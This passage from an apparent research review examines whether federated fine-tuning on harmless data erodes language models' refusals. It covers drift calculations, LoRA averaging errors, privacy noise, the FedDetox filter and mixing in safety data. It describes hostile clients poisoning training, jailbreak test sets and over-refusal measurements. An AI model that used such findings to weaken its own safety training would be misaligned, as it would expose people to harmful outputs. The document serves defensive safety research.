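The half-code result is harder to interpret. Each client had half as many conversations and so, presumably, half as many refusals to learn from, which alone might explain the drop. But training on code could also have weakened refusals as the model was learning them, since centralised training on Python weakened them in the experiments of Alssum and colleagues. A run with 250 conversations per client, no code and the same number of steps would separate the two explanations. If it also scored about 60 on the phrase match, the code did no harm. Either way, a group of software companies that starts from a base model should not expect a few chat logs to supply all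 the safety training the model needs.

Tao and colleagues do not state whether they used base or instruct models. Base models are more likely, because the model names they give lack the word "Instruct" and they built on the software of Ye and colleagues. The starting model determines whether their scores show a loss of safety or a gain. In Noh and Baek's experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a rule-based score of 99.6 before training. If Tao and colleagues started there, training on ordinary chat logs lowered its score by about 9 points with LMSYS-Chat and 15 to 17 with WildChat, which would be serious for a federation with no harmful intent. If they started from the base model, the same scores are probably a gain, because a recent Llama base model refused only 47.5% of direct harmful requests in *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?*.

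The final scores at least set an upper limit on the loss. No model can start above 100, so none can have lost more than 100 minus its final score. Qwen2.5-7B therefore lost less than 3 points on the phrase match and at most 5 on MD-Judge, whichever version the team used. The limit is too loose to be useful for the Llama models. For example, Llama3.1-8B could have lost up to 47 points on MD-Judge after fine-tuning on WildChat.

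The Qwen result is reassuring, but it may not carry over to other data. A Qwen base model in *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* already refused 97.5% of direct harmful requests, so the model may have started out safe and stayed that way. However, the small Qwen model that Zhu and colleagues used was far less safe before training, so being a Qwen model does not guarantee a high starting score. Chat logs are also an easy case because they contain refusals, which can restore some of the safety that training removes.

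### What the chat logs contained

Ye and colleagues describe both LMSYS-Chat and WildChat as safety-aligned data, meaning data from which a model can learn to behave safely. They do not mention filtering either collection for harmful text or report how many of the sampled conversations contain a refusal. Both collections are logs of real conversations, so they may include answers to requests the chatbot should have refused. Some clients in these runs may therefore have been unaware clients rather than clients with clean data.

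This could explain why WildChat produced less safe models than LMSYS-Chat in both Llama experiments. If WildChat's chatbot complied more often, the clients' models would have learned to do the same. Or its chatbot may have tended to give a warning and then answer anyway. A model that copied this habit would do well on a phrase match and badly with MD-Judge, as happened here. Anyone with the 5,000 conversations could check both explanations by running a content filter over them and counting the refusals.

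The choice of data is typical of the field. According to *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), researchers who work on alignment in federated learning typically assume that clients do safety training as part of their instruction tuning. That assumption may suit a federation of chatbot companies, but ten hospitals training on clinical notes would have no refusals in their data. So if forgetting is the main cause of safety erosion, the hospitals' model stands to lose more of its safety training than any of the models in the table.

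### Instruct models trained on medicine and maths

Federated experiments on specialised data usually measure only how well the model does the task. The hospital system for finding drugs and diagnoses is one example, and *OpenFedLLM* contains several more. In that paper, Ye and colleagues trained the base version of Llama2-7B on medical questions, programming, financial news and general instructions, with up to 50 clients. On nine medical tests, the federated model scored an average of 0.446, compared with 0.398 for a client training alone. They did not test whether any of the models refused harmful requests. There seems to be no federated test of refusals for legal data either.

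The large fall that Noh and Baek measured in an instruct model does not fill the gap, because every client's data included harmful text.

Li, Ngai and colleagues (2024) come closest to the missing measurement in *PEFT-as-an-Attack! Jailbreaking Language Models during Federated Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*. They started from four instruct models: LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct. Benign clients trained on one of two harmless datasets, either MedQA, which contains multiple-choice questions from medical board exams, or MetaMathQA, which contains maths problems with step-by-step solutions. Before training, every model had an attack success rate below 4%.

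Some of these runs had no hostile clients, but the team only plotted the results of those runs and didn't report the numbers. They write that attack success rates rose "especially" when hostile clients took part, but they don't say how much the rates rose without them.

Another of their experiments gives an indirect answer. Twelve benign clients and three hostile ones trained Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct for 20 rounds, while the server used various methods to keep harmful updates out of the average. Most of these methods failed, leaving a final attack success rate above 30%. In three cases the model ended about as safe as it had started. The table gives the results for these cases on AdvBench and JailbreakBench, a second set of harmful requests.

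| Benign clients' data | Server's filter | AdvBench | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | none | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| MedQA | DnC | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| MedQA | ClippedClustering | 0.0% | 1.9% |
| MetaMathQA | ClippedClustering | 3.0% | 3.5% |

The rates rose by at most 2.2 points, so the filters must have blocked nearly all of the hostile clients' influence, leaving the training of the twelve benign clients. The filters would not have removed these clients' harmless data, so if it had done serious damage by itself, the final rates would have been higher.

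The training settings make this more impressive. The learning rate was 0.001, twenty times the initial rate in the chat-log experiments, and each step used only four examples. In centralised training, high learning rates and small batches worsened the loss of refusals. With 50 steps per client in each round, the shared model also went through 1,000 sequential steps, as many as in the chat-log runs.

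The result is weaker for maths than for medicine. ClippedClustering also limits the size of large updates, so it may have held back the benign clients. It made little difference on MedQA, where the model's accuracy on medical questions rose from 56.9% to 63.7%, compared with 64.5% under plain averaging. On MetaMathQA the model learned less, with maths accuracy rising from 80.0% to 81.0%, compared with 83.5% under plain averaging. It also kept most of its medical accuracy (53.0%), whereas plain averaging cut that to 26.2%. Its weights probably changed less than they did with plain averaging, which would also protect its refusals.

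These three runs also suffer from selection bias, since they count as evidence only because they ended well. If harmless training had destroyed the refusals in one of the other runs, it would have looked as if the filter had failed to stop the hostile clients. MedQA also has short, fixed answers, like the film reviews that did little damage in Alssum and colleagues' centralised experiments. A model that learns to write long answers to patients' questions might lose more of its safety training.

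In a separate experiment by Li and colleagues, the hostile clients stopped training after the first few rounds, by which time they had raised the attack success rate on AdvBench to as much as 57%. Nine benign clients then continued training on MedQA for about six rounds, and the rate did not change significantly. The medical training did not make the partly damaged model much worse, but it did not repair it either, so a federation cannot count on later rounds of ordinary data to undo an early loss of safety.

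When benign clients fine-tune on exam questions, the loss of safety appears to be small. No comparable federated figures exist for general instruction data such as Alpaca and Dolly, which clearly weakened refusals in centralised training.

### The experiment that would settle it

The easiest missing results to obtain are the safety scores of the starting models, which require no further training. Ye and colleagues and Tao and colleagues could run the AdvBench prompts on those models, use the same scoring methods, and report the results next to the final scores. That would show which scores in the first table are gains and which are losses. MD-Judge would matter more than the phrase match here, because a base model may produce irrelevant text that neither refuses nor helps.

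To find out what federation itself does, a team would need to train the same instruct model on the same harmless data with and without federation. They could start with Guo and colleagues' LoRA run, in which 5,000 Alpaca examples raised the attack success rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 44.8%. A federated version could divide those examples among ten clients and use the chat-log set-up.

| | Centralised run | Federated run |
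|---|---|---|
| Data | 5,000 examples together | 500 examples at each of ten clients |
| Steps in sequence | 1,000 | 100 rounds of 10 steps |
| Examples per step | 48 | 16 at each of three clients |
| Examples processed | 48,000 | 48,000 |

The batch size needs care. If the centralised run also used batches of 16, it would process only a third as much data in the same number of steps. With batches of 48, the two runs are almost the same procedure. Suppose that three clients with equal amounts of data each take a single step of plain gradient descent from weights w, with learning rate η and gradients g₁, g₂ and g₃. The server's average is then

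w_new = w − η (g₁ + g₂ + g₃) / 3

A centralised run would take exactly this step on all 48 examples. Any difference in safety would therefore have to come from letting clients take several steps before averaging, drawing on only three clients at a time, averaging the two adapter matrices separately, or restarting each client's optimiser every round. Varying the number of local steps from one to ten while keeping the total fixed would show how much taking several steps before averaging matters.

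The team should not use Alpaca as the only dataset. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites earlier work in which Llama-2-7b-chat became less safe after training on grade-school maths, and other work in which examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats weakened safety the most. Adding a maths dataset and a set of long answers to patients' questions would cover more of the data that real clients hold. The team should remove refusals from all three datasets, as Qi and colleagues did in 2023, and run a content filter over them to check that the clients' data is benign.

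Evaluators should test the model before training, every ten rounds and at the end, because refusals may weaken slowly and then collapse. The tests should include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, to catch over-refusal. Evaluators should repeat each run at least three times, because identical set-ups have differed by up to 2.5 points. With 500 prompts, the difference between attack success rates of 16% and 10% has a standard error of about 2 points, so an effect of that size would be detectable.

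None of this takes much computing. Ye and colleagues ran their experiments on a single RTX 3090, a graphics card made for gaming. Tao and colleagues report that one federated run with Llama3.1-8B took 2 hours and 35 minutes and used about 21 GB of memory, which would fit on the same card. Three datasets, two kinds of training and three repetitions make 18 runs, which would take about two days at that speed. Adding a second learning rate would double that time, but it would be worth including because Guo and colleagues used a higher one than the chat-log studies.

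If the centralised model lost many refusals and the federated one kept them, averaging would be the reason, and a server could treat it as a modest safeguard. If both lost about the same number, the large body of research on centralised fine-tuning, including its findings on learning rates and safety data, would apply almost directly to federations. If both lost few refusals at the lower learning rate but many at the higher one, the training settings would matter more than whether training was federated, and the server could require safer settings before the first round.

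## Does averaging many clients soften the loss or add to it?

Averaging probably reduces only the part of the damage that differs from client to client. If harmless datasets all push the model in the same direction, averaging preserves that shared push, which builds up for as long as training keeps changing the weights. No published experiment isolates the effect of averaging on refusals, so this answer rests on a simple calculation and indirect evidence, much of it from centralised training.

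### A model with shared drift and client differences

The calculation extends the earlier split between shared and client-specific changes to many rounds. It is a derivation from simple assumptions, not an experimental result. Write client i's update in round t as

u_i,t = s + e_i,t

Here s is the shared drift and e_i,t is the client-specific part. The specific parts have mean zero and typical length σ, and they are independent of one another. If m clients with equal amounts of data take part, the server's average is

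s + (e_1,t + … + e_m,t) / m

Averaging over m clients leaves the shared drift s unchanged and divides the variance of the client-specific part by m, so that part's typical length falls from σ to σ/√m. Over T rounds, the shared drift adds up to T × s. The client-specific parts point in different directions each round and partly cancel, so their sum reaches only about σ√(T/m).

Suppose the shared drift is 0.02 per round and the client-specific spread is 0.1. With 10 clients and 100 rounds, the shared drift moves the model by 100 × 0.02 = 2.0, and the client-specific variation moves it by about 0.1 × √(100/10) = 0.32.

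| Rounds | Shared drift | Specific part, 1 client | Specific part, 10 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.32 |

In the first round, the shared drift is the smaller part even with ten clients, and it would be hard to notice. The cosine similarity between two clients' updates would be only about 0.02² / (0.02² + 0.1²) = 0.04, so they would look almost unrelated. Such low similarity does not mean that the updates will cancel out over a long run.

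The number m counts only the clients that take part in a round, not all members of the federation. Unequal amounts of data reduce the effective number further. Averaging the updates from the three hospitals that held 10%, 30% and 60% of the notes evens out their differences only as well as averaging 1 / (0.1² + 0.3² + 0.6²) ≈ 2.2 clients with equal amounts of data would.

The least realistic assumption is that rounds are independent, because a client usually trains on the same data every time. If the same ten clients take part in every round and their specific parts never change, the leftover of about 0.03 per round also adds up, reaching 3.2 after 100 rounds. That is more than the shared drift and could push the model towards safety or away from it. A larger federation would end up closer to the typical drift, which makes the result more predictable but not necessarily safer.

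Shared drift harms refusals only if it points in an unsafe direction, since clients may also share harmless habits such as an answer format. In centralised training, Wang and colleagues found a shared drift in the danger direction with two datasets. Nobody seems to have measured s and σ for benign clients' updates in a federation.

### Do small losses add up over the rounds?

Oh and Bui (2026), in *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models*, argue that small safety losses can add up to a large one over many rounds of training, even while accuracy on the clients' task stays high. They score a model from 0 to 1 on how well it complies with a behavioural rule, such as refusing dangerous requests. Local training lowers the score slightly, the server averages the slightly worse adapters, and the next round starts from the result. They add that the decline may go undetected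 because the server cannot see the clients' outputs.

This is a position paper with no experiment on the point. The conclusion holds only if the losses keep the same sign and do not shrink too quickly. A loss of 0.005 in each of 100 rounds adds up to 0.5. But if the losses start at 0.005 and each is 10% smaller than the one before, the total never exceeds 0.005 / 0.1 = 0.05.

Losses would shrink in this way if training converged, because the clients would have little left to learn and their updates would be small. A falling learning rate also helps, but only modestly. In the chat-log experiments, Ye and colleagues lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve. If the curve ends at zero, the average rate is half the initial one, so the shared drift in the example would fall from 2.0 to 1.0.

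Safety data could stop the drift from accumulating by pulling the model back. Suppose each round adds 0.02 to the drift, and the refusals in the clients' data undo 5% of the accumulated drift. The drift then levels off at 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.4. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* reports a federated run without hostile clients in which each client had 500 Alpaca examples, 3% of them safety data, and the final model had an MD-Judge score of 95. This is consistent with such a pull, but a final score alone does not show that the pull was the cause.

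The best evidence that the loss accumulates comes from centralised training on one subject after another. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA on medical questions, then legal tasks, then programming, with 5,000 examples and three epochs for each. A combined score for refusals, truthfulness and lack of bias fell from 91.4 to 43.6, and from 88.7 to 39.2 for Mistral-7B-Instruct. Mixing 10% safety data into each stage reduced the loss for the Llama model but still left its score at 64.8.

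These scores only compare the model before the first stage with the model after the last, so the programming stage alone could have caused most of the loss. In some runs, the team used its own protective method, which checked safety after each stage and repaired the model if necessary. Most of the repairs came after the programming stage, which is slight evidence for this explanation.

Training longer on the same data does not always weaken safety further. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), safety generally fell during the first two epochs of LoRA training and then improved, and both eight-billion-weight models ended about as safe as they started. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that training for three epochs instead of one often made little difference to how many harmful requests a model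 answered in English. For some small Gemma and Llama models, a little fine-tuning had already undone most of the safety training, so further training could do little more damage. In other languages, extra epochs sometimes reduced the number of harmful answers, which the paper suggests was because the models were becoming less capable. Some of the late improvement in the first study may have the same cause.

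A federation can resemble either case. Clients in the ten-client chat-log runs reused their data many times, which is closer to repeated epochs, so safety might well have levelled off there. A federation of hospitals that add new kinds of notes every month is more like the sequence of subjects. Oh and Bui allow for clients' data to change over time, and their argument is most convincing for federations where it does.

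The one federated experiment with a sequence of tasks is weak evidence, because three of its ten clients were hostile. In *Safe-FCL*, Ma, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on four safety-related tasks in turn, for 100 rounds each. The clients' data contained both harmful and benign examples on safety topics. Under FedAvg, the rule-based score on the first task's test questions was 46.62 after the first task, and 46.85, 36.60 and 43.12 after the second, third and fourth. The score was already low after the first 100 rounds and didn't fall steadily after that.

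### Results with 10, 50 and 100 clients

Ye and colleagues trained Llama2-7B on LMSYS-Chat in federations of three sizes, with no hostile clients. The last column is a calculation that assumes 500 examples per client and three participants per round, as in the ten-client run.

| Clients | Rule-based score | MD-Judge score | Helpfulness (out of 10) | Passes through each client's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
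| 10 | 82.88 | 66.15 | 4.19 | 9.6 |
| 50 | 77.12 | 55.96 | 4.20 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 79.23 | 54.62 | 4.23 | 1.0 |

The model appears to become less safe with more clients. The MD-Judge score falls by ten points between 10 and 50 clients, more than the six-point spread among the near-identical WildChat runs. The drop of another 1.3 points at 100 clients could easily be chance, and the rule-based score rises slightly there. Each size has only one run, and *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, which compares 150 fine-tuned checkpoints, finds that the random seed alone can change a model's safety score, often substantially.

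The runs also differed in more than the number of clients. If every client held 500 conversations, the total rose from 5,000 to 25,000 and then 50,000. Ye and colleagues do not state how many clients took part in each round of the two larger runs. If it was three, the model would have seen each conversation almost ten times in the smallest run but only about once in the largest. The model probably learned many of its refusals from these conversations, so seeing each one fewer times may have taught it less.

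The drift model does not predict the drop from 66.15 to 54.62 either. With three participants in every round, m is the same for all three sizes, so averaging should work equally well. If 30% of the clients took part per round, m would rise from 3 to 15 and 30, which should reduce the client-specific part without changing the shared drift. The drop is therefore poor evidence that averaging more clients damages safety. The experiment proposed earlier could test this if it also varied the number of clients while keeping the total data and the number of participants per round fixed.

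### Clients with unlike data

Differences between clients' data should increase the client-specific part of the updates, which averaging reduces. They may also weaken the shared drift if some datasets push the model towards refusing and others towards answering. The half-code experiment does not test this, because every client had the same mixture of conversations and code. There seems to be no published comparison of refusals between a run where benign clients hold similar data and one where their data differ.

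"Client drift", the way clients' models move apart when their data differ, is easy to confuse with shared drift. Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026), in *Vision Paper*, measure client drift as the average distance between the clients' weights and their mean. In a small experiment with five clients, it stayed at about 0.10 to 0.12 under federated training. Without a server, when clients exchanged weights only with their neighbours, it peaked at about 0.17. The server keeps the figure low by resetting every client to the mean at each round, but the mean itself can still move a long way from the original safe model.

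Oh and Bui suggest that differences between clients' data could also do harm because each client's adapter may weaken a different part of the safety training. Combining the adapters could then produce a model that behaves inconsistently, though they do not test this. Methods that correct for differences between clients would not remove a change that all the clients' updates share. This fits Noh and Baek's finding that when every client's data included harmful text, models trained with one such method, SCAFFOLD, lost about as much safety as models trained with FedAvg.

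### More local steps per round

In the drift model, a client that takes ten times as many local steps contributes roughly ten times as much shared drift per round. If the server also runs a tenth as many rounds, the total shared drift stays about the same. But clients also move further apart between averages, which makes the drift model less accurate, because each client computes its later steps from weights that no other client has.

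Operators have a practical reason to choose more local steps. *Federated Sketching LoRA* (2025) tested 10, 20, 100 and 200 steps per round with LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct on commonsense questions. Increasing the steps up to 100 reduced the number of rounds needed to reach a given accuracy, but 200 gave no further gain. An operator who went from 10 steps to 100 but kept the same number of rounds would train the model ten times as much, and perhaps cause much more drift than the task required.

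Too many local steps can also prevent training from converging. *FDA-Opt* (2025) compared two federated methods in 50 set-ups with RoBERTa, a small, older language model. The standard method failed to converge in four of the set-ups. Both papers measured how well training worked, not whether the models refused harmful requests. Li and colleagues used 50 local steps in their exam-question runs and found little loss of safety, but they did not vary the number of steps while keeping everything else fixed.

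### Clipping and noise for privacy

Some federations add differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can learn about a single example or client from the trained model. The usual method is to clip gradients or updates, which means shortening any that exceed a set length, and then add random noise.

Clipping should slow the shared drift. In the worked example, each update has a length of about 0.10, so a limit of 0.05 would halve it. The shared drift after 100 rounds would then fall from 2.0 to 1.0. Clipping would also halve what the clients teach the model, and an operator might respond by training for longer.

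Clipping each example's gradient could also help preserve safety by limiting the influence of examples with large gradients. In centralised experiments, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, found that these examples damaged safety more than examples with moderate gradients. They removed the worst examples, whereas clipping would only reduce their influence, and nobody seems to have tested whether that is enough. Clipping a client's whole update would not single out those examples.

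Privacy noise moves the weights in random directions. This movement grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, but it can be very large from the start. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, clients trained 4,096 weights. At a privacy setting of ε = 1, their formula gives each weight noise with a standard deviation of 4.8 times the clipping limit. Across all the weights, the noise is about 310 times as long as the longest gradient that clipping allows. Averaging five clients reduces this only to about 140 times. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, random changes to the weights removed refusals before general ability, so strong privacy noise might weaken refusals even when every training example is harmless.

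Private training can also leave a model almost unchanged. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) measured how much more a model favoured preferred responses after one epoch of centralised training. The margin was 0.39 without privacy and 0.01 with clipping and noise. A model that learns so little may also forget little of its safety training, but it may likewise learn little from any safety data the clients hold. Jiang and colleagues tested privacy noise in a federation, using a model with only 16 million weights. The rate at which it favoured preferred responses fluctuated too much to show a clear trend. No one has yet measured how clipping and noise affect refusals in a federated language model.

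### Averaging the two adapter matrices separately

LoRA adds an error that the drift model leaves out. For two clients with equal amounts of data, the correct average and the one the server usually computes are

correct: (B₁A₁ + B₂A₂) / 2

computed: (B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) / 4 = (B₁A₁ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁ + B₂A₂) / 4

For two clients, the average of the products B₁A₁ and B₂A₂ minus the product of the averaged matrices is (B₁ − B₂)(A₁ − A₂) / 4, so the error disappears if the clients agree on either matrix. *Selective Aggregation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Federated Learning* (2024) gives the general version. With ten clients, the product of the averaged matrices expands into 100 products, and only ten of them combine matrices from the same client. The other 90 pair one client's B with another's A, and *Amortizing Federated Adaptation* (2026) points out that such a pair matches nothing any client learned.

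This error remains as clients are added. If the clients' matrices vary independently from client to client, the expected error with m clients is (1 − 1/m) times the covariance between B and A, so it approaches that covariance as m grows. *CFLoRA* (2026) states that the error compounds over the rounds and worsens convergence.

The effect of this mismatch on refusals is unknown, and it could help or harm them. In the earlier single-number example, the model moved less than it should have, which might protect refusals. In other cases, the mismatched products could push the model in a direction that no client's own training would have taken it.

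*FedEx-LoRA* (2024) removes the error by computing the difference between the two averages and adding it to the original weights W₀. A team could fairly easily check how this correction affects safety by training the same instruct model with and without it and testing both versions on harmful requests. One safety drawback is that removing the adapter no longer restores the starting model once the server has changed W₀, so an operator who may need to undo the training should keep a copy of the original weights.

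## Can clients prevent the loss by filtering or adding data?

Clients can probably prevent most of the loss by mixing a small amount of safety data into their training data. Filtering out harmful text also helps, but only when a client's data contains some. Both measures have worked in federated experiments, though most of the detailed evidence on safety data comes from centralised training.

### A filter for unaware clients

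FedDetox, by Zhu and colleagues, cleans each client's data on the client's own device. A phone cannot easily run a content filter with billions of weights, so the server first trains a much smaller one. Llama Guard 3, which has eight billion weights, rates more than 14,000 prompts as safe or unsafe. MobileBERT, a language model with only 25 million weights, then learns to reproduce those ratings by minimising

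L = α T² D(s‖t) + (1 − α) C

The small model's probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" are s, those of the large model, Llama Guard, are t, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. The temperature T softens both, C is the small model's error on the true labels, and α balances the two terms. The first term trains the small model to match Llama Guard's confidence, so it learns that some prompts are borderline. The second corrects for Llama Guard's mistakes, because the team labeled as unsafe the harmful prompts that Llama Guard had missed.

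Each client then runs the small classifier over its prompts before training. If the estimated probability that a prompt is unsafe exceeds a set threshold, the client turns the example into a preference pair, with a standard refusal r as the preferred response and the original answer h as the rejected one. Training minimises

loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(r) / π₀(r)) − log(π(h) / π₀(h)) ] )

π is the probability that the model in training gives a response, π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy, β sets how far the model may move from that copy, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. At the start, the two models agree and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of the refusal and halving that of the harmful answer lowers the loss to about 0.63.

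### What FedDetox achieved

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with ten clients. In each of 100 rounds, two clients trained rank-8 LoRA adapters. The data contained about 16,000 prompts, 40% of them harmful. The team made part of the harmful data by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in a public preference dataset.

Three of the tests measure attack success rates. AdvBench consists of direct requests. The DAN set contains 1,405 jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a model into complying, for instance through role play. TAP is a program that keeps rewriting a request until the model complies, and the team ran it on 100 AdvBench questions. XSTest mixes unsafe prompts with safe ones that resemble them.

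| Test | Before training | Trained without filter | Trained with FedDetox |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, attack success | 10.8% | 30.8% | 14.0% |
| DAN, attack success | 83.6% | 78.5% | 74.8% |
| TAP, attack success | 67.0% | 77.0% | 61.0% |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts answered | 24.0% | 44.0% | 25.0% |
| XSTest, safe prompts refused | 7.2% | 2.8% | 5.6% |

FedDetox prevented most of the damage on direct requests. The remaining gap of 3.2 points from the starting model could be due to chance, because the test used about 500 prompts. FedDetox also did not make the model refuse more harmless prompts than before.

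The jailbreak results are less impressive than they look. Iterative jailbreaks succeeded 67.0% of the time before any training, 77.0% after training without the filter, and 61.0% after training with it. The filtered model's rate is still high, and with only 100 questions, its six-point improvement on the starting model may be noise. On the DAN set, even unfiltered training lowered the success rate slightly.

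The filter also prevented only part of the drop in accuracy. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids repeating common falsehoods, the model scored 45.8% when trained on clean data, 33.9% on unfiltered data and 38.9% on data filtered with FedDetox.

Replacing harmful answers with refusals worked much better than dropping the examples. When clients discarded the flagged examples, the AdvBench rate was 25.6%, not far below the 30.8% without a filter. Zhu and colleagues explain that the model still needs to learn what to refuse. Harmful examples that the classifier missed may also account for some of the gap between the two methods, though the team does not report how many there were. Replacement can make up for these misses because it turns every harmful prompt the classifier catches into an example of refusal.

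That advantage should shrink with more realistic data. With 40% harmful prompts, FedDetox could turn thousands of examples into refusals, but a client with 500 examples, 1% of them harmful, would get at most five.

Another weakness of FedDetox is that its classifier checks only the prompt. A reckless answer to a harmless question, such as whether to buy a company's shares, would pass the filter. If the classifier wrongly flagged a legitimate question to a poisons helpline about a dangerous dose, training would treat the helpline's correct answer as the rejected response and teach the model to refuse.

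A filter also has to suit the client's data. Noh and Baek found that Llama Guard 3 caught 0.5% of their harmful examples before they tuned it on similar data and 73.7% afterwards.

### Why a content filter cannot help when all the data are harmless

Ten hospitals with clean notes would gain nothing from FedDetox. The classifier would flag only a few examples by mistake, so each hospital would train on nearly the same notes as before.

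The harmless examples that do the most damage look ordinary. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by He and colleagues, who picked 100 harmless examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful ones. Training on them raised the attack success rate above 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that inside one model that processes speech, "When was the polio vaccine developed?" lies close to harmful prompts and "What language is spoken in Monaco?" lies far from them, though the first question would look no riskier to a reader.

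A client could instead filter examples by their effect on the model. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) takes the model's average internal state when it complies with harmful requests and subtracts the average when it refuses. It then scores each training example by how far the example shifts the model along the resulting "compliance direction". In centralised tests on Alpaca and Dolly, the high-scoring examples weakened safety, while the low-scoring ones largely preserved it.

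Open-ended questions with long answers tended to be the riskiest examples, but a hospital that wants a model to answer patients' questions needs that kind of data. Guo and colleagues also found that removing risky examples may not be enough.

If only a few clients hold harmless requests that a model tends to refuse, the other clients' data may dilute the problem. *Safety Offset Learning* varied the share of such requests while keeping the total at 1,000 examples. Small shares had small or inconsistent effects, and the damage grew with the share.

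### How much safety data is enough

Mixing in safety data works whether or not the client's own data are harmful, because it trains the model to keep refusing. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, a model that benign clients trained on Alpaca scored 95 on MD-Judge with 3% safety data and 38.5 without it. The clients started from the base version of Llama2-7B, so the gap largely shows how well 3% safety data teaches a model to refuse. An instruct model might need less to keep the refusals it already has.

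The 3% comes from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* by Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023). They added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 Alpaca examples and trained three base models with LoRA. To make the safety data, they took questions that people had written to provoke harmful responses and had GPT-3.5 write safe answers. A few hundred examples made the models much safer without noticeably reducing their general ability.

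Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, ran a similar experiment with Llama 2 7B and tested smaller amounts of safety data. The table gives attack success rates on SALAD-Bench prompts that include jailbreak techniques. Without safety data, the rate was about 58%.

| Safety examples added to 20,000 | Share of all data | Random safety examples | Refusals from every harm category |
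|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.2% | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 0.7% | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 2.4% | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Most of the benefit came from the first 250 examples, and doubling from 500 to 1,000 added little. These results cover only one dataset size, so it is unclear whether the number of examples or their share of the dataset matters more. The two differ greatly for a client with 500 examples, because 3% of that is only 15.

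Safety data can also protect against harmful text that a filter misses. In centralised experiments by Alssum and colleagues, training on maths problems with 10% harmful examples mixed in led to an attack success rate of 76.7%. Adding safety data equal to 5% of the training set cut the rate to 5.8%. With their replay method, 50 safety examples worked almost as well as 250, with rates of 3.5% and 2.3% respectively.

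### Which safety examples work best

The choice of safety dataset can matter more than the amount of safety data added. *DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) and *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct on ordinary tasks, including maths and medical exam questions, and mixed in one of two publicly available safety datasets, BeaverTails or Aegis. The table gives the average share of harmful prompts that drew unsafe answers.

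| Safety data | Zhang and colleagues, one safety example per 100 task examples | Fang and colleagues, 10% safety data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 6.3% |
| BeaverTails | 59.2% | 31.6% |
| Aegis | 7.5% | 3.6% |
| The team's own method | 4.3% (chosen from Aegis) | 0.6% (written by the model) |

Adding BeaverTails made the model far less safe than adding nothing. Both teams blame low-quality examples. The results of Pham and colleagues suggest a more specific cause. Many responses in such datasets are safe in content but engage with a harmful request instead of declining it. When they rewrote BeaverTails answers as refusals, the data protected the model better than the dataset's own safe answers did. In their other tests, refusals of harmful requests also worked better than either safe answers that complied or refusals of harmless requests.

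Choosing long responses can also make a model less safe. When Zhang and colleagues picked the longest responses in Aegis, the rate for Llama3 rose to 53.7%. They suggest this happened because refusals depend on a response's opening words. A client that sorted safety data by length to find richer examples could therefore seriously weaken the model's safety training.

The most useful examples are those the model currently gets wrong. Zhang and colleagues divided harmful requests into those the model already refused and those it answered, and paired them all with the same one-sentence refusal. In all three models they tested, training on the answered requests gave lower attack success rates than training on the refused ones. Since the refusals were identical, the difference must have come from the requests.

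Their selection method turns this into a score:

score = R(reference answer) − R(model's own answer)

R measures how much closer the model's internal state is to its average state for refusals than to its average state for harmful answers. An example's score is the R of the reference answer minus the R of the model's own answer. If these are 0.4 and −0.1, the example scores 0.5. If the model already refuses and its answer has an R of 0.3, the example scores only 0.1, so a client with room for 15 examples would skip it.

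Fang and colleagues avoid public datasets. They have the model write safety-related requests and answer them, then use a second model to find the unsafe answers, which make up less than 10% of the total. Llama3's harmful-answer rate was 0.6% when they replaced those answers with safe ones and 5.0% when they dropped them. Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern in their federation, which strengthens the case for correcting bad examples instead of deleting them. In a federation, the server could generate this dataset once from the shared model and send it to every client.

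Good safety data protects better on some tasks than on others. Zhang and colleagues found that random Aegis examples cut the rate from 14.9% to 3.3% when Llama3 trained on medical exam questions, but only from 28.5% to 21.8% when it trained on programming. For a Mistral model trained on programming, the rate fell only from 81.9% to 80.7%. A federation of software companies may therefore need more safety data than a federation of hospitals, or safety examples that look like programming requests.

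### When over-refusal begins

Bianchi and colleagues noticed over-refusal of prompts such as "How can I kill weeds?", which resemble dangerous ones only in wording. Pham and colleagues found that over-refusal rose as they added safety examples, even as safety gains levelled off.

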